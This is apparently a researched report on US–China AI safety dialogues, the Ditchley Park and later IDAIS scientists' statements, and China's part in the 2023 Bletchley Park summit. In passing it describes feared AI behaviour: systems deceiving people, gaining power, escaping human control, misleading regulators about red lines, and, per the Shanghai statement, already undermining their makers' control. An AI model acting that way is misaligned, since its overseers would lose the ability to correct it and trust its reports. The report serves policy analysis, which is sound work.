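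Hass, who helps run the Brookings dialogue, later called the official dialogue "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. This counts against the stronger claims for track two talks, because the two governments arrived with different expectations even though track two participants had spent more than four years learning how the other side thought.

The best case that these talks had influence concerns nuclear weapons. Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to limit the use of AI in controlling them (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*). The Brookings and CISS teams had already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use these weapons. But others had also proposed this, including Zeng Yi, who put the idea to the UN Security Council in July 2023.

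After the American national security adviser visited China in August 2024, both governments indicated that a second round of official AI talks was likely (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #17*), but it did not take place. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complained that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue, and its next steps were still under discussion that October. Brookings and CISS had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks by June 2026.

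## The Ditchley Park meeting of October 2023

Some Chinese scientists had joined public warnings about AI months before the Ditchley Park meeting. In March 2023, Huang Tiejun of BAAI signed the open letter from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The center is an American nonprofit.

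Chinese models were behind GPT-4, so a pause would have done little harm to Huang's own laboratory. It would mainly have held up American companies while Chinese ones caught up. His articles on superhuman machines, which go back to 2015, are better evidence of his concern than his signature on the letter. The May statement proposed no policy, so people could sign it without agreeing on a remedy. The center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

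Attending the Ditchley Park meeting involved more than signing either text, which anyone could do from Beijing without knowing the other signatories. Participants spent three days in discussion with Western colleagues, and those who signed the resulting statement endorsed specific demands on governments.

### Organisers and money

The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels mistakenly places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its summit two weeks later.

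Relations between China and the United States were tense that week. On 17 October the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, as Henshall reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing the next day, as the meeting began, so the discussions at Ditchley Park cannot have influenced it.

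FAR AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), says that FAR AI, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems trustworthy, organised the event. Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts frank discussions about the future of democratic countries. Russell convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

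It is unclear which of these people had the idea. In *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR AI credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the dialogue. Heide was then studying Chinese AI policy as a research scholar at GovAI. He had previously researched Chinese data and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies and two consultancies, according to his FAR AI biography, *Fynn Heide*. He also co-wrote the IAPS advice on running AI safety dialogues, published on the same day as the Ditchley Park statement.

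Heide's background makes it less clear that earlier ties were important, because an organiser who already knew the field in China could have drawn up a guest list without help from BAAI, Tsinghua or Concordia AI. Brian Tse of Concordia AI is another possible source of the idea, since he had proposed a track two dialogue on AGI safety in 2019 and was a policy affiliate of GovAI. But Tse did not sign the statement, and there is no public record that he helped plan the meeting.

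It is also unclear who paid for the meeting. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $625,000 ten months before it. FAR AI could spend general support as it liked, so some of this money may have gone towards Ditchley Park. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026, too late to have funded the first one.

### The Chinese signatories

More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, so at least two participants did not sign. Tsinghua AIR confirms that only some participants signed. The names and reasons of those who did not are not public.

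The Western signatories, most of them academics, included Tegmark, Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI. Karine Perset, who worked at the OECD, was the only signatory listed without an affiliation, presumably because she was not speaking for her employer.

Four signatories worked at Chinese institutions. Their earlier ties to the organisers or to other participants are documented, but how each of them came to attend the meeting can only be inferred.

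| Signatory | Earlier ties on record | Plausible route to Ditchley Park |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Discussed AI safety with Russell at BAAI's conference in June 2023 | Russell asked him to be a convener |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Spoke on a Tsinghua video panel with Russell and Tegmark in June 2020; signed the extinction statement in May 2023 | Russell or Yao approached him |
| Zeng Yi | Worked with Cambridge researchers from 2019; signed the extinction statement; briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023 | The organisers knew of him from any of these |
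| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of BAAI; visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute | Ya-Qin Zhang invited him |

Zhang Hongjiang's route to the meeting is the easiest to guess. The official list gives only his position at BAAI, but Tsinghua AIR also lists him as a visiting professor, and he and Ya-Qin Zhang had both worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He may therefore have come through a Chinese colleague, without needing a foreign contact.

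Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang co-convened the meeting as well as attending it. People may invite strangers to a meeting, but they usually want to know and trust their co-conveners, so the two men's earlier contact with Russell is more likely to have mattered. Only a letter of invitation or an account by one of the four conveners would settle whether it did.

### Existential risk in two languages

The conveners wanted to influence talks between governments, and the organisers released the joint statement in English and Chinese on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The scientists first warned that people could easily get around the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then warned of a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control. They added that even systems that did what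 their designers intended could destabilise existing institutions.

The English version concludes that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the Chinese version, which is stronger, the scientists say they believe AI will (将) pose such a risk.

A second difference concerns regulation. In English, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems are safe, but in Chinese they "must" do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licensing system. However, the "existing institutions" that AI could disempower become "existing social mechanisms" (现有的社会机制) in Chinese. This phrase is vaguer and perhaps politically safer, because the Party is China's main institution.

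These differences may be a translator's choices. The Chinese signatories probably did not want a milder text for readers at home, since they accepted a firmer statement of the main risk.

In the press release, the two Chinese conveners spoke about investment in safety research and global cooperation, while Bengio and Russell spoke about restrictions. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before training a system, and Russell said that those who could not do so should not build it, "Full stop." All four had signed the same demands, so the difference was one of emphasis.

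### The demands and China's existing rules

The scientists wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and versions that other people had adapted. They did not specify the level.

China was ahead of most countries in already having an algorithm registry. But a company had to register only if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of the model's abilities. The generative AI rules of July 2023 covered services for the public. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it only in its own laboratory without registering it. The Ditchley Park proposal would have closed that gap. It could also have affected BAAI, which had ties to two of the signatories and had released a family of open models four months earlier.

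The statement also calls on governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. China's three sets of AI rules covered what AI services did and produced, but had no comparable system for monitoring the computing power behind those services.

Another demand was for independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are the most original of these requirements. If a model does something unexpected in a test, even something harmless, its developer does not understand it well.

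Chinese companies filed security self-assessments, and the rules for these were becoming more exact. On 11 October, a week before the meeting, China's information security standards committee published a draft standard for generative AI. According to Concordia AI's summary, reviewers would check 4,000 items of training data by hand and ask the model 1,000 questions. At least 96% of the items and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The tests covered political content, discrimination and privacy, among other things, but a model that could help design a pathogen might still pass them all.

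The scientists also called for red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to keep such shutdowns possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines.

The statement does not specify the red lines, which made it easier to sign but impossible to enforce. Shutting down every copy of a model is also hardly practical once its developer has let the public download it. The closest Chinese text was the Governance Expert Committee's non-binding 2021 norm on human control.

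MOST's new ethics review measures were closer to the idea of checking a system during its development. They required institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields to set up review committees of at least seven people. For some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, the authorities also had to arrange a review by independent experts before development started. Concordia AI noted that Chinese regulations seldom required a review at the research stage. But the measures did not take effect until 1 December, and their impact would depend largely on how strictly officials enforced them.

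The last demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. No Chinese rule set such a minimum. The scientists did not explain why they chose a third. Most of them worked at universities or nonprofits, the kinds of organisation that would receive the government funding, so they had an interest in the figure.

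To adopt the demands for registration and audits, China would have had to widen its existing procedures. Shutdown powers and the spending target would have been new there, as in most other countries. The statement focused much more on existential risk than did President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, which also covered discrimination and the labour market.

### "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress"

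On 26 October, between the meeting and the release of its statement, 24 experts, including all four Ditchley Park conveners, published the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The other two Chinese authors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, had not signed the Ditchley Park statement.

Six experts from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the two texts that month. Xue, Gao and Zeng sat on the Governance Expert Committee, and Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang worked at Tsinghua. As the committee's chair, Xue was the most senior government adviser on AI ethics in China. He signed a warning about human extinction less than a week before a Chinese vice minister arrived at Bletchley Park.

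The paper explains the argument more fully than the statement does. The authors worried that autonomous systems, which plan and act by themselves, could acquire harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until humans could no longer regain control. This could lead to "large-scale loss of life and the biosphere" and even human extinction. Like the statement, the paper calls for registration of frontier models and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also calls for a third of research budgets, as the statement does, but for ethical use as well as safety, so companies could meet the target partly with work on problems such as discrimination.

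The two texts overlap too much to count as independent judgments. Two dozen people seldom agree on a paper within six days, so the authors had probably written much of it before the meeting, and some of the statement's proposals may have come from the draft.

A revised version with 25 authors appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the AI summit in Seoul. Several of its recommendations, described in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, go beyond the 2023 texts. The paper recommends that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. It also calls for strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. It compares the American AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug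 Administration's $6.7 billion.

All four Chinese authors were still on the paper seven months after the first version. If anyone in Beijing was displeased with that version, it did not lead the four to withdraw.

### Had officials approved?

The paper surprised some observers abroad. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that Chinese academics voiced such concerns less often than Western ones, and that China's authorities did not usually welcome petitions and demands. He said that, with a summit about to begin, he would not be surprised if the Chinese authors "had already cleared what they were going to do with some officials".

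Drexel was speculating about the paper, not the Ditchley Park statement. He suggested that any official approval might have come because Chinese officials shared the scientists' worries, or because they saw a benefit in joining the discussion, such as gaining time for China's own AI development.

Tsinghua AIR published the full statement in both languages on the state university's website, including the sentence about existential risk. This is consistent with officials at least tolerating the statement, since a university would be unlikely to publicize a document that had got its dean into trouble. But Tsinghua AIR published it after the meeting, when the Chinese government had announced its own Initiative and was taking part in the summit, so publication does not show that anyone had approved the text in advance. Xue and Zeng also advised ministries regularly and may have known what was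 acceptable without asking.

Concordia AI expected the Chinese conveners' standing to make the proposals more attractive in China. Ya-Qin Zhang later said that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a source in making their policies, according to FAR AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He was well placed to know, but he was also one of the founders of the series and did not name any of the policies.

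### From Beijing to London

Four more meetings followed. Heide and McGurk set up the Safe AI Forum to run them. It began as a project of FAR AI and later became an independent nonprofit, a change FAR AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

| Meeting | What its statement added |
|---|---|
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Five specific red lines, and access to global markets only for countries whose rules meet common standards |
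| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | An international body to prepare for emergencies, early-warning thresholds, and research on ways to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | A warning that some existing systems already undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and a call for systems that are safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Measures against cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups |

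The Beijing meeting supplied what the Ditchley Park statement had left out. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists wanted to rule out systems that:

- can make copies or better versions of themselves unless people have expressly agreed and taken part;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power;
- give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction;
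- can carry out cyberattacks by themselves that do serious financial or similar damage;
- can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

Three of these lines are about what a system can do, whether or not it does it. Regulators can test for such abilities before release, but these lines are very strict, since a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so. The line on power is about behaviour, and the word "unduly" leaves a lot of room for argument.

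The proposal on market access was bold for Chinese signatories because an international audit would determine whether each country's regulations were good enough, whereas the Global AI Governance Initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, among the signatories, so by March 2024 she had publicly endorsed a warning about loss of control.

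Xue and Huang also signed in Beijing, as did the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. The dialogues now reached at least one large developer, ByteDance, that had stayed away from the Geneva talks the previous year. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but this may have been courtesy to distinguished visitors, and it did not commit them to anything.

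In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. They wanted developers to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system is very unlikely to cause harm, because testing alone gives only a rough understanding of a model. Engineers already write safety cases in other industries where failures can kill. States would also need ways to check one another's claims, for example through independent audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. The scientists had already agreed on registration, audits and red lines at Ditchley Park a year earlier, but Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, called the Venice result the first consensus of its kind between scientists from East and West.

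The Shanghai meeting took place around the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and its text became known as the "Shanghai Consensus". The scientists again met Chinese officials and company executives, and Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with officials in private, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. IDAIS lists Tse among the signatories for the first time, along with two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, which helps to write China's technical standards. The Chinese side at Ditchley Park two years earlier had consisted of four prominent scientists.

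The fifth and latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London. Tsinghua AIR (2026) published its statement, which predicts that within a year, groups with very few resources will have some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. Some frontier systems could already carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks. AI had therefore, by the scientists' account, approached or crossed the fourth Beijing red line about two years after they drew it, but nobody had set up the procedures that were supposed to follow.

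The scientists now asked for more practical steps. They said developers should test models before release and delay those with dangerous abilities, under a legal agreement rather than voluntary promises alone. Developers should also give network defenders access before the general public, and companies that make synthetic DNA should have to screen orders. The scientists said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate these measures. They no longer asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety, and they mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the future dangers. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so the two may find it easier to cooperate on misuse than on loss of control, the fear that had brought the four conveners together in 2023.

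## China at the Bletchley Park summit

The scientists at Ditchley Park spoke only for themselves. A Chinese official could attend the Bletchley Park summit only if Britain invited China and Beijing accepted, and neither was certain in the summer of 2023.

The British government at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" governments, according to *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state-run China Daily. In August the government was still refusing to discuss the guest list. UKTN (2023) reported that Darren Jones, a Labour MP, proposed that month a club of the most advanced AI nations, modelled on the G7 but including China. Max Tegmark told O'Callaghan (2023) that the summit's success would largely depend on whether China came. Tegmark had spoken at BAAI's conference in June, so he already knew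 Chinese researchers who shared his worries about AI's risks.

GovAI, the research group with which Brian Tse was affiliated, had held a small workshop on what the summit should achieve. According to Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, because the OECD and the G7 would leave it out and the UN would struggle to make progress. Other arguments were that Chinese policy was still taking shape, that Beijing would more readily accept a framework it had helped to create, and that export controls would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models.

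One participant disagreed, fearing that China's presence would make the summit less productive. Other countries might be less keen to come, and people might speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings could partly solve these problems.

Garfinkel and Heim name only one participant in the GovAI workshop, Fynn Heide, who also helped to develop the Ditchley Park dialogue. He argued that the summit could influence China for the better. As a sign of Chinese interest, and so a reason to invite China, Garfinkel and Heim pointed to the academics who had signed the statement on extinction risk, including Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang. GovAI organised the workshop without government involvement, and there is no record of whether ministers paid attention to it.

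### The invitation

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, went to Beijing on 30 August. He was the most senior British minister to visit China in five years, according to *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, a Reuters report published by VOA. Cleverly argued that isolating China would be a mistake and that Britain needed its help on problems such as climate change. Many saw the trip as an attempt to repair relations, and it is unclear how much he and his hosts discussed AI.

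Formal preparations for the summit began a few days later. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that the prime minister's two representatives, the technology expert Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black, opened talks with other countries and leading AI developers.

The invitation became harder to defend when news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak raised Chinese interference in British democracy when he met Premier Li Qiang in New Delhi on 10 September. According to HuffPost's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith was among those who objected to the invitation.

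Some of Britain's allies were also unhappy. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a brief news summary and a weak source, mentions resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union. China Daily likewise complained of American objections. Sunak was reportedly considering a compromise that would exclude Chinese officials from half of the summit for fear of spying. A Chinese security expert told Global Times that this plan showed the West's tendency to provoke confrontation.

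On 18 September, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily demanded full participation for China and called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation should wait for "like-minded" countries to make the decisions. The editorial suggests that Beijing was interested in attending and cared about being treated as an equal, although it was not a government decision.

Cleverly confirmed the invitation the next day. He said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in ...". The Chinese embassy could not immediately say whether anyone would attend. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, accepted in a Financial Times interview that Britain differed from countries with "less liberal democratic models" but thought it should engage with them. Ministers later repeated Cleverly's reason in a written answer to Parliament, which listed biological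 and cyber attacks among the dangers.

### Did Britain consult Chinese experts?

No public evidence shows that Britain asked Concordia AI or any Chinese scientist for advice before inviting China. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) names four organisations that hosted discussions beforehand, all of them British: the Royal Society, techUK, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute.

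Officials could have learned about Chinese views in other ways. They had heard Zeng at the Security Council in July, and the organisers of the unofficial Geneva talks had briefed them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which publishes research on Chinese AI policy, says its staff worked with Britain behind the scenes on parts of the summit. It is not known whether they gave advice about China.

The timing also makes it less likely that Concordia AI had a role. Participants from outside government learned a month or less before the summit that they would attend, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023). Tse's invitation therefore probably came in October, after Britain had invited his government. He may have talked privately with British officials before that, since he had worked with several of the organisations they were consulting. But China was the second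 most important country in AI, so ministers had an obvious reason to invite it without anyone's advice.

### Truss's objection and Sunak's defence

A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him in a letter to withdraw China's invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation, The Independent reported. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people, and that it saw AI as a means of control and a tool of national security. She also pointed out that Britain had decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and thought the same concerns should have applied to the summit.

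Truss added that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to whatever the summit agreed. This was one of her weaker points, since Britain was seeking a shared statement about risks, not a treaty that China could break. Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, an essay from an investment firm, made a better case, arguing that democracies had not yet agreed among themselves on many of the issues and had little to gain from including a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions.

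Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports that he admitted the invitation might not have been the easy choice but insisted it was right. According to PoliticsHome, Clifford had also argued for a global conversation that included countries with which Britain had "profound differences".

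Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, tried to reassure critics by separating safety from technical progress. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, he said that Britain would share innovations only with its allies, while the summit was about "ensuring the safety of our species". This distinction is easier to maintain in a general discussion of risks than in joint research, where safety and technical progress overlap.

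### Beijing's acceptance

On the morning of Sunak's speech, Dowden confirmed that China had accepted the invitation, but said he would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Four days later, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) still described China's attendance as uncertain. It suggested that Beijing might be leaving itself room to withdraw, particularly since the United States had just tightened its controls on AI chips.

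That same day, Reuters reported that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST, would attend with representatives of the foreign ministry, companies and academic bodies. Chinese state television then confirmed that he would lead the delegation.

The Chinese scientists' two warnings were published too late to persuade Beijing to attend the summit, though officials may have known about them beforehand. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* appeared on 26 October, the day Dowden announced that China had accepted. The Ditchley Park participants released their joint statement five days later, on 31 October. No account from inside the Chinese government shows who argued for going.

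### The Global AI Governance Initiative

While Britain was waiting for China's answer, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's international infrastructure programme. Concordia AI called the initiative the most comprehensive document on international AI governance that China had issued.

Much of the Initiative concerns fairness between countries. China says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and should respect one another's sovereignty when they do so. It wants developing countries to have more say in global rules and to receive help closing the technology gap. It also asks for stronger privacy protection, action against bias and discrimination, and a system of ethics reviews.

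The parts most relevant to catastrophic risk are short. They call for governments to work together to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI, and to set up a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. They also call for research organisations to keep AI under human control and make it easier to explain. Concordia AI thought the reference to terrorists might mean that China was interested in sharing information about such misuse with other governments.

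China also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new international institution to govern AI, but does not specify what powers this body would have. Concordia AI expected China to seek a strong role for developing countries in it. China's preference for the UN helps explain why it could attend a British summit without accepting that Britain should lead. It could use the summit as another place to argue for a process that included every country.

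In the Initiative, China also opposes technological barriers and unilateral coercive measures, which Chatham House reads as a response to American chip controls. The United States had issued the latest controls only the day before. A document this broad, announced by Xi, must have taken longer than a day to write, so Beijing was probably also responding to the previous year's restrictions.

### Wu's speech

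Wu spoke at the summit's opening session on 1 November, sharing a stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him: "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control." Wu also called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, and for using AI itself to prevent risks.

Both the sentence on human control and the testing proposal come almost word for word from the Initiative. The Governance Expert Committee's 2021 wording on human control had reached the summit's opening session, apparently through Xi's Initiative. By then it was official policy, so Wu could use it without any contact with the scientists. His reported remarks at BAAI's conference in June had been mostly about economic and technical progress.

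What Chinese leaders mean by human control is still open to debate. In July 2026 Xi again said that AI should be "always under human control", according to The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a scholar discussing that speech thought Xi's reference to "inherent" risks might show growing concern about AI behaving unpredictably. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published a day earlier, suggested a broader meaning that includes preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. Wu did not explain his sentence, which could have meant either.

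In the rest of the speech, Wu said that large and small countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. He also asked countries to share knowledge about AI and release the technology as open source, so that anyone can use and adapt it.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall that both points hinted at tension with the United States. The first alluded to American chip controls. The second defended the open release of models, which benefits China but which some people in the West had begun to question because of possible misuse. Meta, like Wu, was arguing for open models.

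Outside the opening session, the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative and planned bilateral talks with other countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. This effort had some success, because the British chair's summary lists the Initiative among the international efforts that participants mentioned. The mention was a courtesy and hardly an endorsement, since the same list includes a South Korean proposal and the African Union's work on an AI strategy.

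### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments agreed to the declaration on the first day. The British government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists the European Union and 28 countries, including Britain and China. Press reports and commentaries give totals of 27, 28 or 29, partly because some writers count the EU as a country. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

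The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or through problems of control that arise when systems do not follow human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Chinese government thus signed a text on the two kinds of danger that the Ditchley Park scientists had described, but it did not accept their demands for compulsory registration, red lines or a share of research spending.

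The declaration left governments a lot of freedom. They agreed to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to build risk-based policies, while accepting that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The signatories said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

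| China's position in the Initiative or Wu's speech | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|
| AI should always remain under human control | Loss of control is a risk, and human oversight should be "appropriate" |
| Testing should depend on the level of risk | Safety testing is important, and countries may classify risks in their own ways |
| All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI | No statement of such a right, but support for developing countries' AI capacity |
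| Developers should share AI on open-source terms | Nothing on open-source models |
| Countries should discuss a new governing institution within the UN | No new institution, but cooperation through "existing international fora" and further summits |
| Countries should not set up technological barriers | Nothing on export controls |

Without drafts of the declaration, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which words China proposed. The phrase "existing international fora", which occurs four times, would suit members of the OECD or the G7 just as well as a government that preferred the UN. Brazil, India, Kenya and other signatories had their own reasons to want the passages on development. China accepted a reference to protecting human rights, as it had in UNESCO's recommendation two years earlier.

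### Zeng Yi's roundtable

Three government ministers and Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired four of that day's eight roundtables, and people from outside government chaired the others. Zeng, representing the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the second, on unpredictable advances in frontier AI, and was the only chair from a Chinese institution. He had briefed the Security Council in July, when Britain held the presidency, so his selection is one of the clearer cases in which an earlier appearance abroad probably led to a role at the summit.

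The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each discussion. According to Zeng's roundtable, frontier systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and growing investment would very likely bring more surprises. It is hard to anticipate before release what a model will be able to do, partly because developers can connect it to other systems in so many combinations.

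The participants also thought that AI's risks come from the same properties that make it useful in science or health care. They thought developers should test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and not skip or rush the tests because the benefits look attractive. Sharing evaluation tools would help, but someone would still have to watch for new dangers.

The group's most contentious point was about open models. A developer cannot take back a model with dangerous capabilities once anyone can download it. The group accepted that open release helps research and makes models more transparent, and wanted further discussion of how to balance these benefits against the risks.

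As summit chair, Britain published these summaries after discussing them with the roundtable leaders, so they are not Zeng's own words. But he raised the same worry in his closing remarks. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes him recalling how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from open-source software such as Linux. With large AI models, he said, "we have to think about whether the paradigm for open source can continue".

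At the same summit, Wu had asked for more open release. Zeng was summing up his group's concerns, so his remark is weaker evidence of disagreement with the ministry than if he had argued in his own name. Still, he sat on one of the ministry's committees and was willing to publicly question a policy that Wu, its vice minister, had just recommended.

Zeng also proposed that every country create something like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced, and that these institutes form an international network. ITPro took his appeal as a sign that the declaration was weak, since he was still asking for cooperation after governments had signed it. The declaration promised a research network, but no plan for it existed when the summit ended.

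### Who came from China

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), last updated on the eve of the summit, lists the participating organisations.

| Group on the British list | From China | Total listed |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI | 46 |
| Companies and related bodies | Alibaba, Tencent | 40 |
| Foreign governments | China | 27 |

Baidu, which made China's best-known chatbot, and ByteDance are missing from the list of participants. So are Tsinghua and BAAI, although they had the widest contacts with Western AI scientists. Many of their foreign partners are listed, including Berkeley, where Stuart Russell works; Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute; Tegmark's Future of Life Institute; and Brookings, which ran the dialogue with Tsinghua on military AI. Cambridge, Zeng's main British partner, is not listed.

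Tsinghua's absence suggests that the guest list did not depend mainly on earlier ties, which would probably have put the university near the top. Other considerations may have included a limit on the number of Chinese guests or Beijing's own choice of delegates. Reuters described the academy, Alibaba and Tencent as joining Wu, so they may have been part of an official group. Reuters did not name Concordia AI in that report, and Concordia AI says in its newsletter that Tse was invited.

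The list may be incomplete. It omits Chile, which agreed to the declaration, and includes New Zealand, which did not agree to it until the following year. Press coverage on the eve of the summit also reported that several Chinese academics attending it had signed the Ditchley Park statement. Zeng fits this description. The coverage named Andrew Yao as a signatory but did not make clear whether he was attending. Concordia AI, whose founder was there, mentions no other Chinese institutions from outside government, so Yao's and Ya-Qin Zhang's attendance remains unconfirmed.

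### The second day

Sunak hosted a smaller set of meetings on 2 November. Britain did not include China in its list of "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. British officials declined to say why. According to The Japan Times, however, MOST announced on 3 November that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the previous day.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council supported the ministry's account. They wrote that Wu had attended closed meetings of government leaders, which nobody had publicly acknowledged at the time. They did not explain how they knew, and they published after the ministry had spoken, so their account may not be independent of the ministry's.

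The photograph included Bengio and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, as well as prime ministers and presidents, according to the caption in *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), a Reuters report. Wu's lower rank as a vice minister therefore does not explain his absence. The British government may have wanted to avoid a picture of Sunak beside a Chinese official after weeks of criticism. The United States or another ally may also have objected.

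Under the most important agreement of the day, governments would help test the next generation of AI models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. They also planned to develop common methods and share results where it was safe. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list does not include China, Alibaba or Tencent.

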